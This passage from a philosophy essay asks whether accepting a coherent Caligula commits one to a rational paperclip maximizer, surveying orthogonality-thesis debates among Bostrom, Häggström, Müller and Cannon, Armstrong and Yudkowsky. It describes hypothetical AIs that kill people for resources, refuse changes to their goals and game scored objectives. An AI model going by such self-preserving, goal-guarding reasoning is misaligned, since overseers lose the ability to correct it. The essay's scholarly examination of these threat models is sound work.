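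Giving up the claim about every possible agent seems to leave Street with another problem. If constructivism is itself a judgment about reasons, it is true only relative to a standpoint, and a realist could say that it isn't true relative to his. Guardo denies that it is that kind of judgment. Constructivism implies that Caligula has reason to torture, but many claims have implications for what people have reason to do without being about reasons. For example, whether Guardo had a reason to eat some chocolate cookies depended on whether he liked chocolate. This seems a good answer, but Street still has to persuade realists that her evolutionary argument is more credible than their intuition about Caligula.

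### Reasons from shared social practices

Maclure tries to keep constructivism while giving Caligula a reason to stop. He thinks Street pays too much attention to individuals. In his view, moral norms are more like money or laws, which exist because of what people do together and can't be abolished by any individual. Someone who abuses a child violates such a norm whether or not he accepts it, and Maclure thinks these norms give people some reason to comply. His example of how norms change is Canada's residential schools, which separated Indigenous children from their families. Few Canadians now defend that policy, and he attributes the change largely to Indigenous people's resistance.

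Maclure thinks a coherent Caligula is conceivable but "highly improbable", because the norms of the people we grow up among shape our values. On this view, it would take something like mental illness to produce one. But the reductio only requires that Caligula be possible. Maclure's better answer is that a Caligula living among us would have some reason to obey our norms even if he didn't care about them.

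This answer gives up subjectivism, since some of Caligula's reasons would then depend on the values of the people around him and not on his own. Maclure concedes that his theory offers no way to criticize a society made up entirely of coherent Caligulas. He replies that real societies contain people with different values, who can usually find grounds for criticizing unjust institutions. This reply is reasonable if the aim is to explain how actual moral criticism works. But a critic who thinks that Caligula has no good reason to torture his prisoners will presumably think the same if he moves to a city where everyone else is a torturer too.

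## 2012 to today: what irrational human desires are said to show about machine goals

Maclure thinks a coherent Caligula is improbable because people absorb the norms of those they grow up among. A machine may not have had any such upbringing. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have a goal as odd as any human eccentric's. One of his examples was a paperclip maximizer, a highly capable machine whose only final goal, the only thing it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual story, it turns the whole Earth into paperclips, including all the people. Bostrom also imagined a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, which closely resembles Rawls's example of a man who counts blades of grass.

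### Intelligent but perhaps not rational

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis were intelligence and the other were goals, there could be an agent at almost any point. "Almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine with a strong desire to be unintelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

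Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers, such as Parfit, use it to mean more than this. He quoted Parfit's description of the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays and, without saying whether the man is irrational, claimed only that he is "not necessarily unintelligent". The man could be brilliant at arranging his operations for Tuesdays even if he lacked some sensitivity to objective reasons that a fully rational person would have.

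The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with realism about reasons. Bostrom focused on intelligence because he wanted to predict what machines would do, and an irrational machine can still be powerful. He also limited the thesis to what is possible, so it doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximizer.

### From Tuesdays to paperclips

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, uses the Tuesday man to argue against Bostrom. The argument runs roughly as follows:

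1. It is irrational to be indifferent to future Tuesdays, because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.
2. A good enough reasoner would recognize this.
3. It is also irrational to pursue paperclips for their own sake, because they aren't worth pursuing and other things, such as pleasure, are.
4. A good enough reasoner would recognize this too.
5. A reasoner who recognized it would stop pursuing paperclips.
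6. So a sufficiently intelligent machine would not go on maximizing paperclips.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't consider this argument conclusive and is about 50% confident that the orthogonality thesis is true. The argument requires realism, so followers of Hume and Street will reject its first step. Realists also have grounds to doubt the later steps.

The post makes a good point that we can't establish the orthogonality thesis just by imagining a brilliant paperclip maximizer, as people often try to do. We can also imagine someone who is brilliant at everything but denies evolution, yet we would expect a vastly better reasoner than ourselves to accept it.

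### Would a good reasoner recognize the mistake?

Parfit's description of the Tuesday man makes the second step doubtful. The man knows all the ordinary facts and thinks clearly, but is still indifferent to agony on Tuesdays. Parfit needed this for his argument against subjectivism, because if clear thinking always removed the indifference, subjectivists could agree that the man has a reason to avoid the agony, since he would want to avoid it after ideal deliberation. But if the indifference can survive clear thinking, the example gives less support to the prediction that a clever machine would see its mistake.

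A reader made a similar objection in the comments on the post. The Tuesday man is smart enough to notice that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary label, but he still wants something ridiculous. Parfit was making a claim about what it is rational to want, not about what a reasoner would discover. If we assume that any very intelligent machine would be rational in Parfit's sense, we have already assumed that Bostrom is wrong.

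Bentham's Bulldog could answer that the man has missed the fact that Tuesday's agony gives him a reason to avoid it, which a much better reasoner would notice. The post compares moral truths with truths about mathematics and about what is possible. A machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus and that there can't be a married bachelor. If it can work out these truths by thinking, perhaps it can also work out that paperclips are pointless.

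But someone who believes in married bachelors will eventually contradict himself, whereas the Tuesday man may never do so. Another commenter compared the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many separate, coherent clusters. On this picture, reasoning moves you toward a cluster near where you started, and the true cluster looks no different from the others. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning not only makes beliefs coherent but also lets us grasp new truths. That may be right, but almost everyone who has called the Tuesday man irrational already hated pain on Tuesdays as much as on other days, so their verdict is weak evidence of what a mind with a different starting point would conclude.

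Both sides also appeal to real people. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), lists less admirable scientists, including the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons program. Neither kind of example helps much, since scientists are human and most begin with some sympathy for others.

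### Would recognizing the mistake change the goal?

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why the machine might keep making paperclips even if it concludes that they aren't worth making. Suppose it is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for choosing between the two goals, and its goal at that moment is still to make paperclips. It therefore compares how many paperclips each choice would lead to, and keeping its current goal will nearly always lead to more.

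Häggström imagines one exception, in which a stronger machine captures the paperclip maximizer and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips. The maximizer agrees, but only because this will result in more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that another goal was better. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have this kind of fixed final goal, which his critics may deny.

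Häggström thinks the machine could be expected to stop for moral reasons only if three controversial claims were all true:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Even a machine that gave up paperclips to follow the moral truth might not spare us. If that truth were that only pleasure matters, the machine might convert us into whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

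The third claim is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them. Dung argues that internalism gives no reassurance about machines. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics but have no inclination to do what they recommend. They say that she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to do these things, because a sincere judgment would move her. They can likewise say that a machine that answers every ethical question correctly and then turns everyone into paperclips has made no genuine moral judgments, but this wouldn't stop the machine from killing everyone.

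This is a serious problem for the fifth step of the argument. We could define "recognizing" that a goal is pointless so that it requires losing interest in the goal. The fifth step would then be trivially true, but the fourth would be much harder to defend, because intelligence alone might not produce that kind of recognition. Parfit made the same complaint about people who define "thinking clearly" so that clear thinkers always want the right things.

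Bostrom points out that a belief might motivate an agent, but not enough. A machine could have some desire to spare people and a stronger desire to make paperclips. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this would last, partly because modern systems get their goals from training rather than from engineers writing them in directly. But that makes a machine's goals harder to predict, and gives us no particular reason to expect good ones.

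### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the use people make of Bostrom's thesis. They summarize the standard argument that AI threatens human survival in this way:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
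3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. In the first, it means general intelligence, since a superintelligent machine is one that far surpasses people at nearly everything. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person brought up to maximize paperclips could reflect on that goal and give it up, so a machine that surpasses us at nearly everything should be able to do the same.

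One could try to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. To test this, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. It is dangerous only if it can think about the world outside the game. For example, it might realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Yet people who worry about such machines assume it would never conclude that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this limit on its thinking arbitrary.

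A Go program might think about being turned off but not about whether other things are more important than Go, because only the first thought helps it win. Häggström adds that greater intelligence leads an agent to reject more falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for winning at Go" to this program, it will correctly reject the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them, other things being equal. However, a realist will say that "better" doesn't mean that, so this reply won't persuade anyone who already believes in objective values.

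Dung's reply avoids the problem. He allows that the machine might be the best moral reasoner in the world and would be able to reconsider its goal, but says it might still have no motive to change that goal. People sometimes change their most basic aims, but Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like our drives to eat and breathe, which we don't give up after reflection.

Müller and Cannon briefly consider the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation. They then ask whether a superintelligent machine with no motivation would be dangerous. It probably wouldn't be, but the paperclip maximizer is strongly motivated to make paperclips, even though it has no moral motivation.

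### Armstrong's argument that such machines can exist

Armstrong leaves moral realism aside and asks which machines are possible. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would maximize any reward signal it was given. No real computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine asking an agent with such unlimited powers to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis has to say that, for some goals, even this designer would fail, and so would a human society, even with a million years and enormous resources.

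He also has an argument about oracles, which are superintelligent machines that accurately answer questions about the world:

1. Suppose we could build an oracle that predicts the consequences of any decision.
2. We could connect it to a machine of roughly human intelligence that wants to make paperclips.
3. Before each decision, the second machine could ask the oracle what would happen if it chose each option, and then choose the one that led to the most paperclips.
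4. The two machines together would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximizer.

The first step seems safe, because any superintelligence has to be able to predict the consequences of its own actions, and it would be strange if nobody could put this ability to another use. A critic might still doubt that the second machine would keep paperclips as its goal. Armstrong suggests adding a simple program that counts the paperclips and threatens to erase the rest of the system if there are too few. The threat need not make the system less intelligent, just as people held at gunpoint will do almost anything without becoming less intelligent.

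Müller and Cannon could say, perhaps correctly, that the combined system has only instrumental intelligence. But the system would be just as dangerous, and they acknowledge that instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a stronger claim. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. Yudkowsky thinks a machine could do the same calculations simply because it wanted paperclips, without being defective in any way. He says this would be false if the machine could keep its goal only by having a blind spot that also made it worse at planning.

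Critics would therefore do best to look for such a drawback. Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation may be linked to learning to respond to its other features. He cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, most ways of building a very capable machine might also give it some moral sensitivity. That would make a paperclip maximizer less likely, though still possible.

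Limited evidence from existing machines points the other way. Dung notes that engineers can train a system to do well at almost any objective they can score. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by going around in circles forever, a behavior about as pointless as making paperclips. He leaves open whether engineers could use such varied objectives to train a machine that can handle many complex real-world tasks.

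### Newer arguments against orthogonality

Two recent papers challenge the thesis more directly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This may be a good reason to think the scenario unlikely, but Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports that an AI model understood ethics and human intentions well in tests based on science fiction, and presents this as evidence against orthogonality. But the thesis concerns what a machine wants, and a machine can understand ethics without wanting to be good. *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a machine that could get top marks in an ethics exam and still care only about making tiny titanium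 cubes.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objectively correct values whatever its designers want. It also points out that moral agents can break moral laws, and that this is why we can blame them. But then a genuine moral agent could know the correct values and act against them. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) treats moral reasoning and the intention to do what is right as separate capacities. Lu thinks an AI would need both, along with the ability to reflect on its moral views, to have an ethics of its own. A paperclip maximizer might be capable of moral reasoning without intending to do what is right.

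In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think it unlikely that most people in a future society will both identify what is good and be motivated to pursue it, even with superintelligent advisers. If they are right, it seems even less safe to assume that thinking would lead a machine whose original goal was making paperclips to pursue what is good, since people at least start with similar values.

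## Does accepting coherent human eccentrics commit one to a rational paperclip maximizer?

Gibbard's Caligula and the paperclip maximizer have a lot in common. Each has a single ultimate aim, knows the relevant facts, plans well and would keep its aim after reflection. Bostrom compared the machine with the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, but the essay *Subjectivism and moral authority* pairs it with Caligula, as another agent we can't fault for incoherence or factual error. Someone who accepts Caligula as rational may therefore seem bound to accept the machine too. But "accepting the machine" could mean agreeing to any of these claims:

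- **Existence:** a coherent paperclip maximizer could exist.
- **No Mistake:** it would make no rational mistake in pursuing paperclips.
- **Reason:** it would have a normative reason to make paperclips.
- **Likelihood:** somebody is likely to build one.

### Which claims depend on Caligula

Nothing about Caligula implies that a paperclip maximizer could exist. Yudkowsky treats the claim that one could exist as a claim about computer science, and adds that it implies nothing favorable about paperclips. Judging Caligula irrational wouldn't refute the claim either, since an irrational machine can still be powerful.

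How likely a paperclip maximizer is to be built is also a separate question. Bostrom thought in 2012 that a machine with a simple goal like making paperclips would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That is a claim about engineering, and it doesn't depend on what we conclude about an imaginary emperor.

No Mistake and Reason are the claims at issue. Parfit and Chappell agree that an agent like Caligula makes no procedural mistake, but they deny that he has a reason to torture anyone. They can say the same of a paperclip maximizer. Reason follows from coherence only if one also accepts Grounding, the claim that an agent's idealized desires fix that agent's reasons.

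| Claim about the machine | If Caligula makes no rational mistake | If Caligula is irrational |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Doesn't follow | Could still be true |
| No Mistake | Follows if coherence and good information are the only tests, and the machine has values | Depends on what is wrong with Caligula |
| Reason | Follows only with Grounding as well | Depends on what is wrong with Caligula |
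| Likelihood | Doesn't follow | Could still be true |

Korsgaard thinks Caligula's fault is that he doesn't value humanity, and a paperclip maximizer has the same fault. But someone might condemn Caligula only because he wants something terrible for its own sake. That objection wouldn't apply to the machine, which doesn't want anyone to suffer and kills people because it can use their atoms. Parfit thought that wanting parsley on the moon was an excellent whim, so he might not have minded a fondness for paperclips as such.

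A closer human parallel would be Rawls's grass counter, if he had an army and used it to clear away cities for lawns. If he is irrational, it is because of what he doesn't care about. So a critic of Caligula's cruelty needs a further premise to condemn the machine, such as that other people's lives give everyone reasons, which most realists would readily accept.

### The case for commitment

The argument for commitment is strongest against Street. It goes roughly like this:

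1. On her theory, a judgment about your own reasons is mistaken only if it conflicts with your other judgments about reasons, given the ordinary facts.
2. This standard doesn't mention what the judgments are about, or what kind of body, upbringing or ancestry you have.
3. There could be a machine that judges that it has reason to make paperclips, and whose other judgments all fit with this one.
4. So this machine would not be mistaken, and it would have a reason to make paperclips.

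Anyone who accepts Caligula but rejects the paperclip maximizer has to find a difference between them that matters by Street's standard. The worthlessness of paperclips doesn't matter, because torture is worse than worthless and Caligula meets the standard anyway. Being nonhuman doesn't disqualify the machine either. Street's character Indy may owe his detachment from pain to a bizarre evolutionary history, and in the comments on exapologist's blog post about her theory, Angra Mainyu lists aliens who hunt humans for sport alongside Caligula.

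*Subjectivism and moral authority* describes a machine, Clippy, that would satisfy step 3. Clippy has a rich enough psychology to care about paperclips, represents them as "to-be-made", and would go on doing so after exhaustive reflection. Suppose you and Clippy arrive at an empty planet. You want to turn it into a utopia, Clippy wants to turn it into paperclips, and neither of you will share or compromise. On the subjectivist view the essay examines, this fight is, from an impartial perspective, no different from one between Clippy and Staply, a machine that maximizes staples.

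Appealing to the meaning of "good" would give neither you nor Clippy an advantage. You could say that your word refers to things like love and joy, so paperclips are not good in your sense, but Clippy could argue the same way from its own use of the word.

The argument seems valid, so someone who wants to keep Street's theory and avoid the conclusion has to resist step 3.

### Valuing paperclips or only producing them

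Yudkowsky describes two ways to understand a paperclip maximizer. On the first, "makes more paperclips" plays the role in the machine's reasoning that "is better" plays in ours, so the machine has something like values, which happen to be about paperclips. On the second, which he thinks is deeper, the machine answers only factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action would lead to and which action would lead to a lot of them. On this view, it has no opinion about the value of anything, so it isn't disagreeing with you about the value of human life when it takes you apart for your atoms.

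On Street's theory, a machine that answers only factual questions has no reasons, because it makes no judgments about reasons to which her test could apply. Making no rational mistakes doesn't make it rational, since a thermostat makes none either. Street describes valuing as experiencing some things as counting for or against others. One of her examples, in a passage Walden quotes, is experiencing someone's youth and inexperience as ruling out a harsh reply. A machine could calculate that seizing a steelworks would lead to more paperclips without experiencing the steelworks as calling for anything.

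This difference blocks the inference from Caligula to machines that value nothing, but not to Clippy, since *Subjectivism and moral authority* stipulates that Clippy really values paperclips. The difference does make Clippy's existence harder to establish, because Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments are about machines that are good at bringing about an outcome. Those arguments could succeed without showing that any machine could value paperclips in Street's sense. Bostrom even allows for a highly intelligent system with nothing in it that clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires. Someone who reaches Reason by combining Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's case for Existence with Street's theory may therefore be talking about two different machines. Müller and Cannon make a similar complaint about the word "intelligence" in arguments that AI threatens human survival.

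Walden's complaint that Street is vague about valuing matters more for machines than for people, since nobody doubts that Caligula values suffering, but it is hard to say what a machine would need in order to value something. One possible test, which goes beyond Street's definition, is whether an agent can regard itself as having failed. Caligula can reproach himself if he oversleeps and misses a chance to torture someone. Suppose a fault makes the paperclip maximizer produce staples every Thursday. If it regards the staples as a mistake, it seems to have a standard of its own. If it doesn't, we could just as well say that it has no fault and that its goal is to make paperclips on most days and staples on Thursdays.

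### Whether the machine has to feel anything

Street's talk of "experiencing" suggests that valuing might require feeling. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Müller and Cannon quote, leaves open whether a superintelligent machine would be conscious. If valuing requires feeling, a machine that feels nothing doesn't value paperclips.

A rule that agents need feelings to have reasons would have to apply to people too. Imagine a Caligula who gets no thrill from torture but calmly orders it because he judges that there ought to be more suffering. If he has a reason to torture, then feeling isn't necessary, and we can't exclude the machine for lacking it. If he doesn't, we can still imagine a machine that has feelings, so the rule only changes which agents we have to consider.

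Giving the machine feelings can also spoil the example. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Chappell objected that Indy's choices seemed sane only because pain felt different to him on Tuesdays. Chappell wasn't discussing machines, but a similar problem arises if Clippy feels delighted by every new paperclip and miserable when it runs out of wire. A hedonist could then agree that Clippy has a reason to make paperclips, because making them would make it feel better. To find out whether the goal itself gives Clippy a reason to make paperclips, we have to imagine that it has whatever feelings valuing requires but gets no pleasure or relief from making them.

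### Whether it has to think of itself as having reasons

Yudkowsky compares a paperclip maximizer to Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he expects he would then kill them, and the maximizer likewise refuses to give up its goal.

Gandhi and Yudkowsky's machine would both refuse to have their goals changed, but Gandhi can also ask whether his opposition to killing is justified. Caligula has likewise thought about other ways of living, and finds them dull. The machine only calculates how many paperclips a change would lead to, and that calculation doesn't cover whether its goal is justified. So the fact that it would keep its goal each time it rewrote its own program doesn't show that the goal would survive reflection in the sense that theories of idealized desires require.

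Some machines couldn't reflect on their goals at all. Müller and Cannon note that AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a reward-maximizing agent, cannot revise what it maximizes. Caligula's rationality doesn't imply that such a machine is rational, because Caligula could have questioned his aim.

However, a machine might be able to question its goal thoroughly and still keep it. If Müller and Cannon are right that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, it is easier to imagine a machine as reflective as Caligula. To rule out a machine that reflects this way and keeps its goal, one would have to show that reflection would always lead it to change its goal.

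### Are paperclips too strange to value?

Caligula's cruelty and the ideally coherent anorexic's concern for her figure are extreme versions of things many people feel, but hardly anyone cares about paperclips for their own sake. Bostrom argues that human minds form a small cluster among all possible minds, so that even people as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbors. Even an intelligent alien would probably have evolved, so we could expect it to care about things like food, injury or its offspring, but a machine need not care about any of these.

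This makes the machine's point of view harder to imagine, but it doesn't seem to make the machine less coherent. A man who collects paperclips might gradually lose interest in everything else, and then become willing to kill people to enlarge his collection. Surgeons might then replace his brain, a little at a time, with electronics that work in the same way. He would end up very strange and dangerous, but it is hard to find the point at which he started to contradict himself. Arguments from small steps can mislead, since a man who loses one hair at a time does eventually go bald. But anyone who thinks that familiarity matters has to explain how it affects coherence.

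exapologist's own version of constructivism could provide an explanation. On this version, natural selection gives a species its basic judgments about value, and these give reasons to all its members. Applied to Caligula, this would presumably mean that he has a reason to stop torturing people because he is human, even if he personally doesn't care. The machine doesn't belong to a species, so it would have no such reason. The machine would then be *easier* to accept as rational than Caligula. But this view departs from Street's, because it lets other people's values determine Caligula's reasons. A critic could also replace him with a member of a species that evolved to love cruelty.

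Humans may not be so similar in what they would value after reflection. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a tendency in discussions of AI risk to distrust more and more agents, including humans, to reshape the universe according to the values they would have on reflection. If reflection could move your neighbor's values far from yours, it is not very reassuring that you both dislike cruelty and enjoy music now.

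Clippy's strangeness may matter more for whether we can blame it than for what reasons it has. *Subjectivism and moral authority* suggests that Clippy may seem too alien for our usual judgments of right and wrong to apply. Perhaps this is why people are indignant at Caligula but only afraid of Clippy. That is a difference in how we respond to them, though, and an agent we can't blame can still have reasons.

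### Coherence with only one goal

Most people find it hard to be coherent because they care about many things. An agent with only one ultimate goal can't have a conflict between ultimate goals, so one might object that its coherence is trivial and doesn't count toward its being rational. This objection applies equally to Caligula, but not to Gibbard's anorexic if she also values the life she is giving up and has decided that her figure matters more. One could therefore accept her as rational and reject both Caligula and the paperclip maximizer.

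Barros proposes that we think of an agent as the set of that agent's coherent values. He was writing about people, but if we apply his proposal to the paperclip maximizer, the agent consists of one value, as Caligula would too, and one value hardly seems enough to make an agent.

Giving the machine more goals easily avoids this objection. Suppose it wants paperclips most, but also wants staples and to avoid wasting energy. It would have to decide how many paperclips to give up for a staple, and keep such decisions consistent. Its coherence would no longer be empty, even though its values would be just as odd.

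A single goal, such as maximizing paperclips, can also leave open whether a plastic paperclip counts, whether one too big to hold paper counts, and whether a million paperclips for certain is better than an even chance of three million. A person might settle these questions by asking what she liked about paperclips, but the machine has no other values that could settle them. Caligula would similarly have to decide whether a minute of agony is worth more to him than a week of toothache. If nothing in an agent's values settles such questions, that doesn't make the agent incoherent, but there may be no fact about what it has most reason to do.

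Once the machine has answers, Street's theory handles it unusually easily. Her rule about *necessary* means gave the diner no reason to choose the soup in particular. In a similar example from Walden, Igor, an insulted man from an honor culture, seems to have a reason to fight a duel even though he might save his honor by humiliating his opponent in some ingenious way. A maximizer doesn't have this problem, because if one plan would lead to more paperclips than any other, following it is necessary for making as many as possible.

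### What a Humean, a Kantian and a realist should say

All three should agree about a machine that produces paperclips but doesn't value anything. It has no reasons and makes no rational mistakes, and we should deal with it as we would with an avalanche. They disagree about a machine that values paperclips, knows all the ordinary facts and has reflected on its goal.

A Humean constructivist who accepts the coherent Caligula should say that this machine makes no mistake and has most reason to make paperclips, even out of us. None of the differences above gives her a good reason to deny this. (Hume himself could say only that its goal is not contrary to reason.) But the machine's reasons don't oblige us to help it, just as Caligula's don't oblige us to help him, and our own values give us excellent reasons to stop it.

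She can add that the machine may have reason to bargain. *Subjectivism and moral authority* suggests that agents who care about things as different as paperclips and pleasure may have strong reason to commit to norms that leave each room to pursue its own ends. Bostrom describes how a machine might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and let others check that it had done so, because they wouldn't trust it otherwise. It would then care about something besides paperclips, though only because this had seemed the best way to get more of them. But a machine that can take what it wants doesn't need anyone's trust. The essay also suggests that agents might commit to such norms from behind something like a veil of ignorance, but a machine that knows how strong it is may not care what it would have agreed to there.

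A Kantian should ask whether the machine can step back from its goal and consider whether to pursue it. If it can, Korsgaard's argument applies to it as much as to the Mafioso, and valuing paperclips commits it to valuing everyone's capacity to choose. A Kantian therefore has to say that such a machine would be making a mistake, but she can accept that it could exist and might irrationally keep making paperclips.

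Her case against the machine is no stronger than her case against Caligula, because the machine, like him, can rely on its reasoning while valuing it only as a means. If her argument does work, we would owe the machine some respect even while we were disarming it, because a machine that can deliberate has the capacity we are supposed to value in everyone.

A realist like Parfit should say that the paperclip maximizer reasons flawlessly but is wrong about what matters. On this view, its victims' lives give it decisive reason to stop, even if no amount of reflection would lead it to agree.

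But if reasons don't depend on what anyone cares about, one might worry that the machine could be right. *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021) discusses Carlsmith's similar question of whether it is possible that we should maximize helium. It answers that the fundamental truths about what we ought to do could not have been different. It adds that we know them independently of experience, if we know them at all, so it isn't clear that mistaken views about them are "possible" in any deep sense.

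This is a good answer to someone who thinks the truth about what matters could have been anything. It is less useful against Clippy, who could equally claim to know, independently of experience, that paperclips necessarily matter most. If people necessarily matter more than paperclips, Clippy's view could never have been true. But the realist's grounds for believing that they do are the same intuitions she relied on against Caligula, and Clippy doesn't share them.

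Even if the realist is right about what matters, she hasn't yet shown that we have the authority to order Clippy to stop. *Subjectivism and moral authority* describes Bob, who refuses chemotherapy although he would do much better by his own standards with it. We can tell Bob he is making a mistake, but that doesn't obviously entitle us to give him orders. Similarly, if pleasure were the only thing of value, Clippy would be pursuing the wrong goal, but the realist would still have to explain why it must obey anyone who demands that it maximize pleasure. People could defend themselves against Clippy without settling that question.
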